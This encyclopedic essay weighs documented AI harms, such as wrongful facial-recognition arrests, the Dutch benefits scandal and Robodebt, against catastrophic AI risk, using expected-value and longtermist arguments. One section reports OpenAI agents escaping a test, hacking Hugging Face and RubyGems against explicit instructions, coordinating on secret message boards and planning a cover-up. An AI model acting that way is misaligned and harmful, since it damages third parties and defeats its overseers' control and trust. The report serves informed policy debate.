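# Weighing certain present harms against uncertain catastrophic AI risk

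## The two kinds of harm and what it means to weigh them

Weighing present AI harms against catastrophic AI risk is a problem in ethics and public policy. AI already harms people in many ways, including false arrests, wrong accusations of fraud and discrimination in health care. Many researchers also think that more capable systems could kill a large part of humanity, or all of it, though they differ widely over how likely that is. Money, expertise and political attention are limited, so governments, charities and research bodies have to decide how to divide them between the two problems. People who agree on the facts about AI can still disagree about that division, because they hold different views on what makes one harm more pressing than another.

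Both kinds of harm were in the news in September 2026. On 15 September Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, sued the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and one of its detectives. *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Fargo police had used facial recognition software to link her to a bank fraud, and that US marshals arrested her at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was looking after four young children. She spent six months in jail. *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) reports that her bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the crime, and that she said she had never been to North Dakota. The authorities dropped the charges, and the police chief later admitted errors in the investigation.

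The week before she sued, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Constantin (2026) describes the response in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent.

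Lipps's imprisonment is a documented harm, an injury AI has already caused, with a record of what happened and to whom. Hubinger's estimate concerns catastrophic risk, the chance of an event that kills very large numbers of people or does comparable damage. Forecasters set different thresholds for catastrophe, so a percentage means little unless the reader knows which event it describes. Existential risk is a narrower category, the chance of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed 200 million people would be a catastrophe, but humanity would probably recover from it.

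Documented harms can be large. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, cite the Dutch tax administration, which relied on AI-generated risk profiles when it wrongly accused families of fraud and demanded large repayments. Tens of thousands of families fell into poverty.

### What the two causes compete for

Research money is the obvious thing to divide between the two kinds of harm, but reliable totals are scarce. The AI critic Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, guesses that people who warn of AI doom have raised close to a billion dollars, perhaps more, but he gives no tally and is hostile to them. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?* that classification matters before anyone compares projects. Whether a study of bias or privacy counts as "AI safety" research affects which funders will consider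 it and whether officials treat the researcher as an expert worth consulting.

Legislators and regulators also have limited time. In a statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, Janet Haven of the research institute Data & Society granted that doomsday is a possible risk but saw no real-world evidence that would justify giving it lawmakers' undivided attention. She wanted them to work on matters such as how employers use AI to hire and manage staff.

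How we weigh the two kinds of harm also affects what the law requires. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had jailed after a false face match. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge held that the Constitution forbids an arrest based solely on an AI system's uncorroborated conclusion. That rule protects people in Osorio's position but does nothing to keep a future system under its developers' control. A duty to test the most powerful models for dangerous abilities before release would help with control, but it would not prevent wrongful arrests like his.

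Public attention is the resource people argue over most, and it is unclear whether one side's gain is the other's loss. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) explains that if the total attention for work on catastrophic risk and work on present harms is fixed, more for one means less for the other. But alarm about one may increase the total by enough to leave the other better off too. Häggström reports two early studies that suggest such spillover. One found that attention and resources for AI ethics rose through the rest of 2023 after a burst of publicity about extinction, although many other things changed that year. In the other, an experiment, people first exposed to safety concerns showed more support for tackling ethical problems. Häggström calls neither conclusive. Even if attention does spill over, an agency with a fixed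 annual budget still has to take from one programme what it gives to another.

### Five distinctions

The usual contrast between certain present harm and uncertain future catastrophe is slightly misleading. Lipps's six months in jail are certain, but no budget can undo them. Money can compensate Lipps or reduce the number of such arrests next year, and that number is uncertain, as is human extinction within a decade. The difference is that wrongful arrests have a track record. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports over a dozen linked to the technology in recent years, whereas there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate a rate.

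A separate distinction is whether the person at risk can be identified. Lipps was an identified victim, a particular person whom others could know was in trouble at the time. A statistical life is one that is expected to be lost within a group, without anyone knowing whose it will be. If a faulty hospital tool kills one patient in 100,000, a network that treats a million patients should expect ten deaths, but nobody can name the ten in advance. Governments put a figure on preventing one such death, called the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people pay for small reductions in their own risk. Future victims of a catastrophe are statistical, but so are the patients whom a biased hospital tool will fail next year. The distinction between identified and statistical people therefore does not match the one between documented harm and catastrophic risk.

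One can also judge an act ex ante, by each person's prospects beforehand, or ex post, by how people fare once the outcome is known. For example, when a police force adopts face matching, the ex ante harm to each resident is a very small chance of a false arrest. A year later, the ex post result is that one resident has lost six months to a false arrest and the rest have lost nothing.

Another distinction is between present and future people. A ten-year-old who would die in an AI catastrophe in 2035 is alive now, while the grandchildren she would have had are future people. Writers long called the two camps "near-term" and "long-term", which suggests that concern about catastrophe is concern for people not yet born. Häggström proposes dropping those labels. By 2024, estimates of how soon AI able to cause a catastrophe will exist (called "timelines") had often shrunk from decades to less than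 ten years. Hubinger's forecast puts people alive today at risk, including Angela Lipps.

The distinction people most often overlook is between total risk and marginal risk reduction, the amount by which a measure lowers a probability. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent and a new testing law would bring it to 9.9 percent. The risk is enormous, and the law reduces it by a tenth of a percentage point. The same distinction applies to documented harms. According to Osorio's complaint, his local police department already had a policy that face matches were only leads and could not establish identity. If so, a second policy with the same wording would probably have prevented nothing, however serious the problem of false arrests.

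### Expected value

The standard tool for comparing an uncertain benefit with a surer one is expected value: the sum of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Let *p* be the chance of some loss and *L* its size. Without any measure, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. A measure that lowers the chance by Δ*p* leaves an expected loss of (*p* − Δ*p*) × *L*. Subtract, and the benefit of the measure is

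expected value of a measure = Δ*p* × *L*

or, in words, the cut in probability times the size of the loss. The total risk *p* has dropped out. It matters only as a ceiling, since no measure can remove more risk than there is.

In an invented example, a research programme would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills 8 billion people by one in a million. Its expected value is 0.000001 × 8,000,000,000, or 8,000 deaths averted. For the same money, a repair to hospital software would prevent 500 deaths with certainty, an expected value of 500. On this measure the research programme is sixteen times better, although it will almost certainly save nobody. If the programme lowered the chance of catastrophe by less than about one in 16 million, the hospital repair would rank higher, and no instrument can measure the difference between a reduction of one in a million and one of one in 16 million.

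The calculation was easy because both losses were deaths. Six months in jail is a different kind of loss, and including it requires a moral judgement from outside the formula about how many such jail terms are as bad as one death.

Expected value also doesn't depend on whether people's risks are linked. Suppose everyone on Earth faces a one-in-a-thousand chance of death. If the risks are independent, as with scattered accidents, about 8 million people will almost certainly die. If they all depend on a single event, there is a 999-in-1,000 chance that nobody dies and a 1-in-1,000 chance that everybody does. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, and so is the expected number of deaths. Moral theories disagree about whether the difference between the cases should matter.

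### Whether catastrophe is improbable

Hubinger's estimate of a 10 percent chance of losing 8 billion people is too high to fit the common description of AI catastrophe as a "low probability, high magnitude" risk. It amounts to 800 million expected deaths, so someone who believes it can find it alarming without any reasoning about tiny probabilities. Critics accept the arithmetic but reject the figure. Marcus thinks machines will presumably become superintelligent at some point, but he sees no sign that they are trying to take over now or will soon. He adds that nobody has convincingly explained how hostile machines would kill every human. His objection is stronger against extinction than against a lesser catastrophe.

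The phrase also conflates the two quantities that the formula separates. A person can believe that the total risk is above 10 percent and that any one grant or regulation would shift it by a millionth. Doubts about acting on small probabilities would then still apply to each measure, even though the total risk is not small. How much to trust the estimates is a separate dispute.

### The dispute since 2023

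On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It also calls it crucial to address the harms people already feel. Two weeks earlier Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, had urged people to focus on today's problems rather than science fiction. On the day the statement was published, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent. They argued that if the signatories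 really thought current systems might wipe everyone out, the companies among them should shut their data centres at once. A few weeks later members of the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), the main academic meeting on AI's social harms, issued their own statement, which drew on their research into biased and inaccurate systems and did not mention extinction. Alan Chan, who had helped collect signatures for the extinction statement, signed this one too. In early 2024 Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, accused AI companies of steering regulators towards imaginary scenarios.

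The dispute intensified again in September 2026, when Coxon's post passed 150 million views and the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. A Pentagon official dismissed the warnings. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that it hardly matters whether the executives are sincere, since talk of extinction lets them avoid answering for known harms just as opposition to data centres is growing. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), called the claims overblown and a case of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its own regulation to its advantage. The accusation of self-interest fits some speakers better than others. Coxon said he had left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested and had nothing to gain from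 raising the company's value.

### The main answers

Some argue that policy should address documented harms before harms that are only forecast. Defenders of expected value would fund the measure that prevents the largest expected loss, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. Their critics warn that this leads to fanaticism, the view that a gamble with even a tiny chance of winning is better than any guaranteed good if the prize is large enough.

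Some philosophers start instead from people's moral claims to be helped, which are stronger the more a person stands to gain or lose. Many of them resist aggregation, which means adding up many people's smaller claims until they outweigh one person's larger claim. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Others appeal to rights that no sum of benefits can override, and to corrective justice, which requires those who wrongfully harm people to repair that harm.

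A last group argues that the choice is less stark than this suggests. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would judge every effort to reduce harm from AI on its merits, whichever camp it comes from. Brauner and Chan trace both kinds of harm to common causes, including weak accountability and developers' inability to build systems that reliably behave as intended.

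## The case for putting documented harms first

People who want policy to start with documented harms usually accept that AI could do far worse, but they argue that legislators, funders and journalists should deal with the harm AI already causes before harm that is only forecast. Gary Marcus thinks extinction by 2030 is a fantasy but still expects AI to cost lives. He also thinks letting the companies regulate themselves is not enough, according to Moriarty (2026) in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, takes a milder position. He told Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, that people should of course worry about an apocalypse, but that the worry crowds out questions such as how policy could encourage firms to use AI to assist workers instead of replacing them.

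Two groups of academics also do not dismiss the danger. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, in *AI and the falling sky* (2024), would keep extinction on the agenda alongside other urgent concerns, though they think it gets too much weight because it attracts headlines. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in their 2023 essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, would let research on extinction risk continue but would not rank it with pandemics and nuclear war.

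Gebru goes further, as do Bender and Hanna in their book *The AI Con* (2025), and regards the extinction scenario as a story that helps to sell the product. In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) quote the book's view that "Doomers" and "Boosters" are two sides of one coin, since both believe that powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable. netwars' review, *The AI Con* (2025), adds that Bender and Hanna want people to turn from speculative risks to present harms.

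### Three records

Two of the best-documented cases of automated injustice come from governments. From about 2013 the Dutch tax administration used a self-learning risk model to score claims for childcare benefit, and officials examined the high-scoring claims by hand. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model had scored claims partly on whether applicants were Dutch nationals. It judged this unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax administration €2.75 million the following year. Parents missing documents for even a small part of their childcare costs often had to repay the whole benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. In *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", December 2020), a parliamentary committee concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned a month later. Affected parents could claim at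 least €30,000 each, and by 2025 the authorities had recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims.

The model's role was limited to selecting whose claims to check. Officials made the ruinous demands by applying a harsh repayment rule. Many families also came under suspicion because officials were investigating their childminding agency for fraud. AI helped make the system discriminatory, but much of the damage would have happened without it.

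Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used no AI in the modern sense. Welfare payments there depend on a person's income each fortnight. The scheme's software divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and treated the result as their income for every fortnight. Someone might have earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Averaging gave A$1,000 for each fortnight, so the person seemed to have lied for six months and received a demand to repay a debt, which they then had to disprove.

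When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against some 433,000 people. The government had collected roughly A$751 million of this. It refunded that money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The royal commission that investigated the scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report. Its witnesses included the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt demands.

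In a recent American case involving current AI, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in February 2024. She alleged that he had become dependent on its chatbots and that the company had designed them carelessly. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims proceed, declining at that early stage to accept the company's argument that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no court will decide whether the chatbot contributed to the boy's death.

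The evidence of harm is strongest for the oldest technology. Investigators established in great detail what Robodebt did, but Robodebt used simple arithmetic. The Garcia case involves a modern language model, and its central allegation remains unproved. People who say that the harms of present-day AI are certain are often relying on evidence about older and simpler software.

### What a record adds

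The records show how the harm came about, which matters more for prevention than certainty that it happened. An official who had dropped income averaging in 2015 would have stopped nearly all the false debts. Nobody can point to a rule that would similarly prevent human extinction. Jecker and colleagues suggest that ordinary risk management can still help, because risk depends on the hazard, people's exposure to it and their vulnerability, all of which can be reduced. They propose a culture of safety, early attention to safety in design and preparation for crises. These measures are sensible, but there is no record from which to calculate how much they would lower the probability of extinction.

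A known remedy can also go unused. Government lawyers in Australia had advised in 2014 that averaging did not comply with the law, but the scheme went ahead. More research would not have protected those 433,000 people, who needed officials to obey the law and somebody with the power to make them. Cases like this give lawmakers and regulators a strong reason to act on documented harms, but are a weaker reason to spend research funds on them.

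Another argument appeals to what we owe people who are suffering now. The blog post *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, listing low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people among those whom AI already harms. She argues that waiting for a threat that also reaches the most privileged person in the world implies that the others' injuries do not matter until then. Jecker and colleagues add that extinction does not wrong people who never come to exist because of it. That is a good reply to someone who rests the case for preventing extinction on future generations, but it does not answer Hubinger's forecast, in which the dead would include the workers on Whittaker's list. Still, people whom an institution has already wronged may be owed repair as well as protection.

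Blame is also easier to assign when the harm has already happened. This was Gebru's central point in an interview with the Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻), *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026). She asks whether a company whose chatbot says something dangerous to a child will plead that the chatbot said it. The speech defence in the Garcia case came close to that argument. Democracy Now! quotes her view that AI companies lobby for "self-policing" to avoid liability under existing laws.

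Knowing who caused an injury makes it easier to punish and repair, but doesn't make it worse for the victim. In the two best-documented cases the culprit was a government, which suggests a need for rules on how officials use software but is little evidence about AI companies. The companies building the systems that Coxon fears can also be identified.

### Whether the warnings serve industry

In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), Gebru hears a coded message in AI companies' warnings about their own products, that the technology will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She connects the warnings with the share listings planned by OpenAI and Anthropic, and with the defence contracts they want. Richard Seymour argues similarly in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who say their work could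 end humanity are also saying that it is supremely important and needs enormous investment.

Marcus makes the same charge, but he thinks many insiders sincerely believe what they say. In his view, a decade of such talk has still made the leading companies richer and more powerful, because venture capitalists invest billions more each time someone announces that AI will kill everyone.

The version about motives is difficult to test. Gebru told Duran that the companies were raising the alarm because of their coming share listings, and then that they were using it as an excuse not to list. Because her theory fits both outcomes, neither one supports it much. Marcus's version, about effects, can be checked, but the evidence for it is thin. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in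 a year, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction was spreading. They found no evidence that the talk caused the growth. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it both excited investors and frightened researchers.

A warning can be true even when it serves the interests of the person giving it. If someone has a stake in the answer, that is a reason to give their word less weight and look for evidence that does not depend on it. The same applies to people who offer reassurance. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the 2023 essay against making extinction a global priority, is a vice president at Google. Nick Clegg, while he was a senior executive at Meta, also said that current problems deserved people's full attention. Swoboda and colleagues observe that executives in the tobacco and energy industries usually played down their products' dangers.

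Some of the sharpest answers to this charge have come from the left, where it is most popular. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, argues against the left's habit of dismissing alarm about catastrophic AI risk as "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates a product's power and so helps the company selling it. He points to a bill planned by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban the development of superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI research until the United States has a strict safety regime, and direct the government to seek treaties. It is odd to call this alarm a sales pitch, because the bill would outlaw the product. Its sponsors also don't fit the picture of alarm and hype as two sides of one coin, since people who propose a ban evidently don't think the technology is inevitable.

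Gebru can point to a different response from Washington, the voluntary safety standard that President Trump and executives of several AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. She told 澎湃新闻 that the event was a performance and that self-regulation was exactly what the companies wanted. The standard followed weeks of warnings about extinction from company executives. Sanders and Casar had announced their plan earlier that month, shortly after news that OpenAI's systems had broken out of a test and hacked another company. Whether Congress goes beyond the voluntary standard will be better evidence of whom the warnings served than any inquiry into the executives' sincerity.

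### How much the argument needs AI to be weak

The charge of salesmanship has more force if the products are worse than their makers say. Gebru still calls language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they produce plausible sequences of words without understanding them. The phrase comes from a paper she co-wrote before Google forced her out in 2020. In the same interview she discussed a US naval patrol that nearly boarded an ordinary merchant ship because an AI-generated report had wrongly identified nuclear material on board. She argues that people rely on such systems in dangerous settings because talk of a "machine god" has misled them about what the systems can do. Her example shows that unreliable AI can cause a catastrophe, but she rejects the idea that superintelligence is the danger.

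Unreliable systems can also be very capable, and Bender and Hanna's argument is weaker on this point. A hostile review, *"The AI Con" Con*, complains that their book would have described the AI of 2020 well enough. The events of 2026 support this criticism. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) recounts how about 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They used secret message boards they had built to coordinate the attack, and planned how to cover it up. Phillips adds that they did this despite explicit instructions not to access the web. OpenAI has since confirmed that its agents also attacked RubyGems, a store of code used across the software industry. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed break-ins by their own agents.

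Gebru blames OpenAI's researchers, who she says trained models to exploit security flaws and then failed to isolate them properly. That is a fair account of how the agents reached the internet, and OpenAI should answer for it, but it doesn't explain the agents' disobedience and concealment. Whether the agents understood anything matters little to Hugging Face, which they hacked. The attack is also hard to place in a debate between present and speculative harms, because it is both a documented harm and evidence about how a much larger one might begin.

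### The distraction argument

Most of these writers also say that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from articles in the press:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI (a) increases hype and investment, (b) lets technology executives dominate policy debate while they argue for self-regulation, (c) lets AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and (d) leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
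2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

Therefore, talk of existential risk distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is over whether they are true. For each effect in the first premise, the paper examines whether it exists, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. The findings mostly favour the people giving the warnings. On (d), for instance, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. That evidence is now dated. The White House standard is a better example of (b) than any the paper considers. The Sanders–Casar bill would legislate for future AI, as (d) describes, but it came shortly after a real attack, so talk may not have been the cause. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future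 of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, so readers who discount testimony from interested parties should discount his too. But the paper sets out its reasoning step by step, and the argument does not depend on trusting him.

The argument depends on its second premise, that attention, money or legislative time is more or less fixed. If it isn't, all four effects could be real without distracting from work on false arrests or reducing its funding. Richards and colleagues defend the premise on the grounds that governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics have limited time, and funders must choose. They give asteroids as an example of a known threat to humanity on which we spend little because we have more pressing uses for the money. Swoboda and colleagues reply that attention can grow, though they concede that there may be some trade-offs. The studies that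 Häggström reports also suggest that public concern can grow, so the premise is more plausible for a regulator's staff or a parliamentary timetable than for public attention.

Even if attention to catastrophic AI risk does distract from documented harms, it does not follow that documented harms should come first. A fire alarm distracts people from their work, but nobody objects if there is a fire. Anyone who objects to a distraction assumes that it matters less than what it interrupts, and that assumption needs its own support, such as the victims' claims or the low odds of catastrophe. Richards and colleagues rely on the odds, calling extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely.

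They also give a reason to think waiting is safe. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and it could do without people only once the whole chain from mining to construction was automated. Each step towards that would be a visible checkpoint at which people could stop. If so, putting documented harms first carries little risk, because there will be time to change course. Swoboda and colleagues think only the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence is reliable. After that, they argue, the system could make money on financial markets or persuade people to act for it.

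A further difficulty raised by the Hugging Face attack is that people may not recognise later warnings. Futrelle quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated the attack, as doubting that there will be another warning as clear before it is too late, because future swarms could hide their tracks better and companies could play the problems down.

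## The case for comparing by expected value

If people may fail to recognise the next warning, waiting for a record of catastrophe before spending anything is also risky. Somebody has to decide how much to spend on protection against an event that has never happened. Defenders of expected value would decide this the way governments decide whether to put a barrier on a dangerous bend, by comparing the cost of the measure with the loss it is expected to prevent. They would count a death caused by a faulty hospital tool the same as a death in an AI catastrophe, and ask how many deaths a given sum would prevent.

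Two different arguments compare harms by expected value, and critics often respond to the wrong one. The present-people argument counts only people alive now, while the longtermist argument also counts everyone who would live later if humanity survives. A person can accept the first and think the second absurd.

### Counting only people alive now

The United States had 341.8 million people in July 2025, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026). Suppose a programme lowers the chance that an AI catastrophe kills all of them by 0.1 percentage points, or one in a thousand. The expected number of deaths averted is

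341,800,000 × 0.001 = 341,800.

The current value of a statistical life in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updated in March 2026, is $14.2 million. So the programme is worth

341,800 × $14.2 million ≈ $4.85 trillion.

Economists infer the $14.2 million mainly from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. If workers typically want $1,420 more a year to accept an additional 1-in-10,000 chance of death, then 10,000 of them together receive $14.2 million for one expected death. The catastrophe programme is worth $14,200 per person. Many households could not pay that much, and the wage studies measure much smaller changes in risk, so there is reason to treat the total with some care. Analysts also discount benefits that arrive later. If the protection came only after ten years,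 a 7 percent annual discount would cut the total to about $2.5 trillion.

The same method gives a value for preventing harm that AI causes now. A repair to hospital software that prevents 500 deaths is worth $7.1 billion, and a government should pay for it if it costs less than that. Since the Reagan administration, American agencies have had to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations this way. But in January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on health benefits when it sets limits on air pollution (Feldscher, 2026, *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*).

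Shulman and Thornley give the fullest version of the present-people argument in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. They take their probabilities mostly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10 percent for AI, 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war and 3 percent for engineered pandemics. The combined risk is about 17 percent, or 1.85 percent per decade if the danger is the same in every decade. An American's chance of dying this way in the next ten years would then be about 1 percent, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

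Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over the decade, and they assume it would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. They define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least five-ninths of humanity, so each American's risk of dying in one falls by 0.055 points. In a population of 330 million, that prevents 181,500 expected deaths. They value each death prevented at only $7 million, the bottom of the official range, and assume the government pays everything at the start while the benefits arrive after ten years, discounted at 7 percent. The package is still worth $646 billion. About $517 billion of this goes to Americans alive today, which is also more than the cost. With figures they consider more realistic (a cut of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate), the benefit is about $8 trillion, twenty times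 the cost.

The margin is thinner if analysts value years of healthy life, as they often do in medicine. At $100,000 a year, the cautious version of the package is worth about $412 billion, barely more than it costs. At $50,000, a threshold that American researchers have cited for decades, the package as a whole costs more than it is worth. Shulman and Thornley think this threshold is arbitrary and out of date, and that many of the individual measures would still be worth their cost.

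Most of the money in their package would go to vaccines, protective equipment and a national system for finding new pathogens in waste water, with at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. The AI portion is easier to justify in one respect, because on their cautious figures $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about one in 65,000. It is harder to justify in another, because nobody can calculate its value from past events alone, as one can for the pandemic measures. A pandemic as bad as Covid-19 comes about once a century, and Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. A measure that cut the annual chance of another by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, even if a far worse pandemic were impossible.

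The package can also pass a cost-benefit test without being the best use of the money. If it reduces the risk to 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, it averts 5 million expected deaths worldwide at $80,000 each, or $16,000 each if the reduction is 0.5 points. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) estimates that malaria bednets save a life for about $4,000. A government willing to spend $14.2 million to prevent one American death should buy protection at either price. A charity would do better to buy bednets, unless the AI measures are far more effective than the rest of the package.

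Under this method, governments should fund every measure that meets a threshold of expected value, whether it prevents present harms or a possible AI catastrophe. Many remedies for documented harms easily meet that threshold, as dropping income averaging from Australia's Robodebt scheme would have.

### How much of the economy to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones starts from Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's output to limit a disease with a death rate of about 0.3 percent, though he does not claim that this was the right amount. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head.

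In his model, people consume part of their income and spend the rest on safety. At the end of a period, normally ten years, humanity either dies out or carries on. The risk that remains after spending an amount *x* is

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−α*x*)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and α sets how quickly money removes that share. In the baseline, Jones assumes that the risk is 1 percent, that half of it is removable, and that spending a whole year's output would eliminate half of the removable part. He gives future generations no weight. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of output every year, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Optimal spending falls to 7.2 percent if a year's output removes only a fifth of the removable risk, and to 5.9 percent if only a fifth of the risk is removable. Counting one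 future generation as large as the present one raises it to 29.5 percent. Across 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random, optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent, but it was zero in a third of them, mostly when the risk was low and money did little to reduce it.

These shares look much too high by the paper's own premises. Jones calculates that removing all the removable risk would be worth 60 percent of one year's output. Spending 15.8 percent of output for ten years would cost 158 percent of a year's output and remove only two-thirds of that risk. The model seems to compare ten years of spending with a value of life that he measured against one year's output. If all ten years of spending count, spending a year's output buys a risk reduction worth 30 percent of a year's output. Even the first dollars, which do the most good, return about 40 cents each, so with his baseline inputs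 the right amount to spend is zero.

That doesn't defeat the argument, because the answer depends heavily on the inputs. With his other assumptions unchanged, spending returns more than it costs once the ten-year risk of extinction exceeds about 2.4 percent. At 10 percent, the low end of Evan Hubinger's estimate, the first dollars return about four dollars each. Someone who thinks the risk is 1 percent and someone who thinks it is 10 percent can therefore use the same method, value lives equally and reach opposite conclusions about the same programme.

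Another economic model, from Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), compares futures in which AI takes over the economy and makes people rich with futures in which it kills them. With realistic aversion to risk, a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to avoid extinction, and might prefer never to build such systems if the risk could not fall to zero. The conclusion reverses only if human wellbeing can keep rising without limit as consumption grows. Growiec and Prettner infer that the world invests far too little in AI safety. However, a high willingness to pay shows how valuable avoiding extinction would be, and gives little indication of how much a billion dollars would reduce the risk.

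### Adding future generations

The longtermist argument rests on how much extinction would destroy. In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that humanity could one day settle other star systems and last for billions of years. If every happy life counts equally, whenever someone lives it, then each year of delay in reaching that future means that an enormous number of happy lives are never lived, and failing to reach it would mean the loss of far more. Bostrom calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. He concluded that for utilitarians who add up all wellbeing, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

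Bostrom later made the point by counting only people on Earth. If a billion people live here at any time for another billion years, the future holds about 10^16 lives (ten thousand trillion). Reducing existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point, a change too small for anyone to notice, would then save 100 million lives in expectation. Ord drew on the same idea in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, which put the chance of existential catastrophe within a century at one in six. He also argued from what we owe to the generations who handed civilisation down to us.

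Greaves and MacAskill developed the idea into a view they call strong longtermism. In the most important decisions people face today, they argue, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, meaning roughly everything more than a century away. Most of its benefits arrive then, too. They estimate how many people could live in various scenarios:

| Scenario | Future lives |
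|---|---|
| Humanity stays on Earth for a million years | 10^14 |
| It settles the solar system | 10^27 |
| It settles the Milky Way | 10^36 |
| It settles the Milky Way as conscious digital beings | 10^45 |

The expected number of future lives is an average over possible futures, weighted by their probability, so the futures with the most lives dominate it. Giving humanity an even chance of dying out soon only halves the estimate, while giving biological humans one chance in ten thousand of filling the Milky Way adds 10^32 lives to it.

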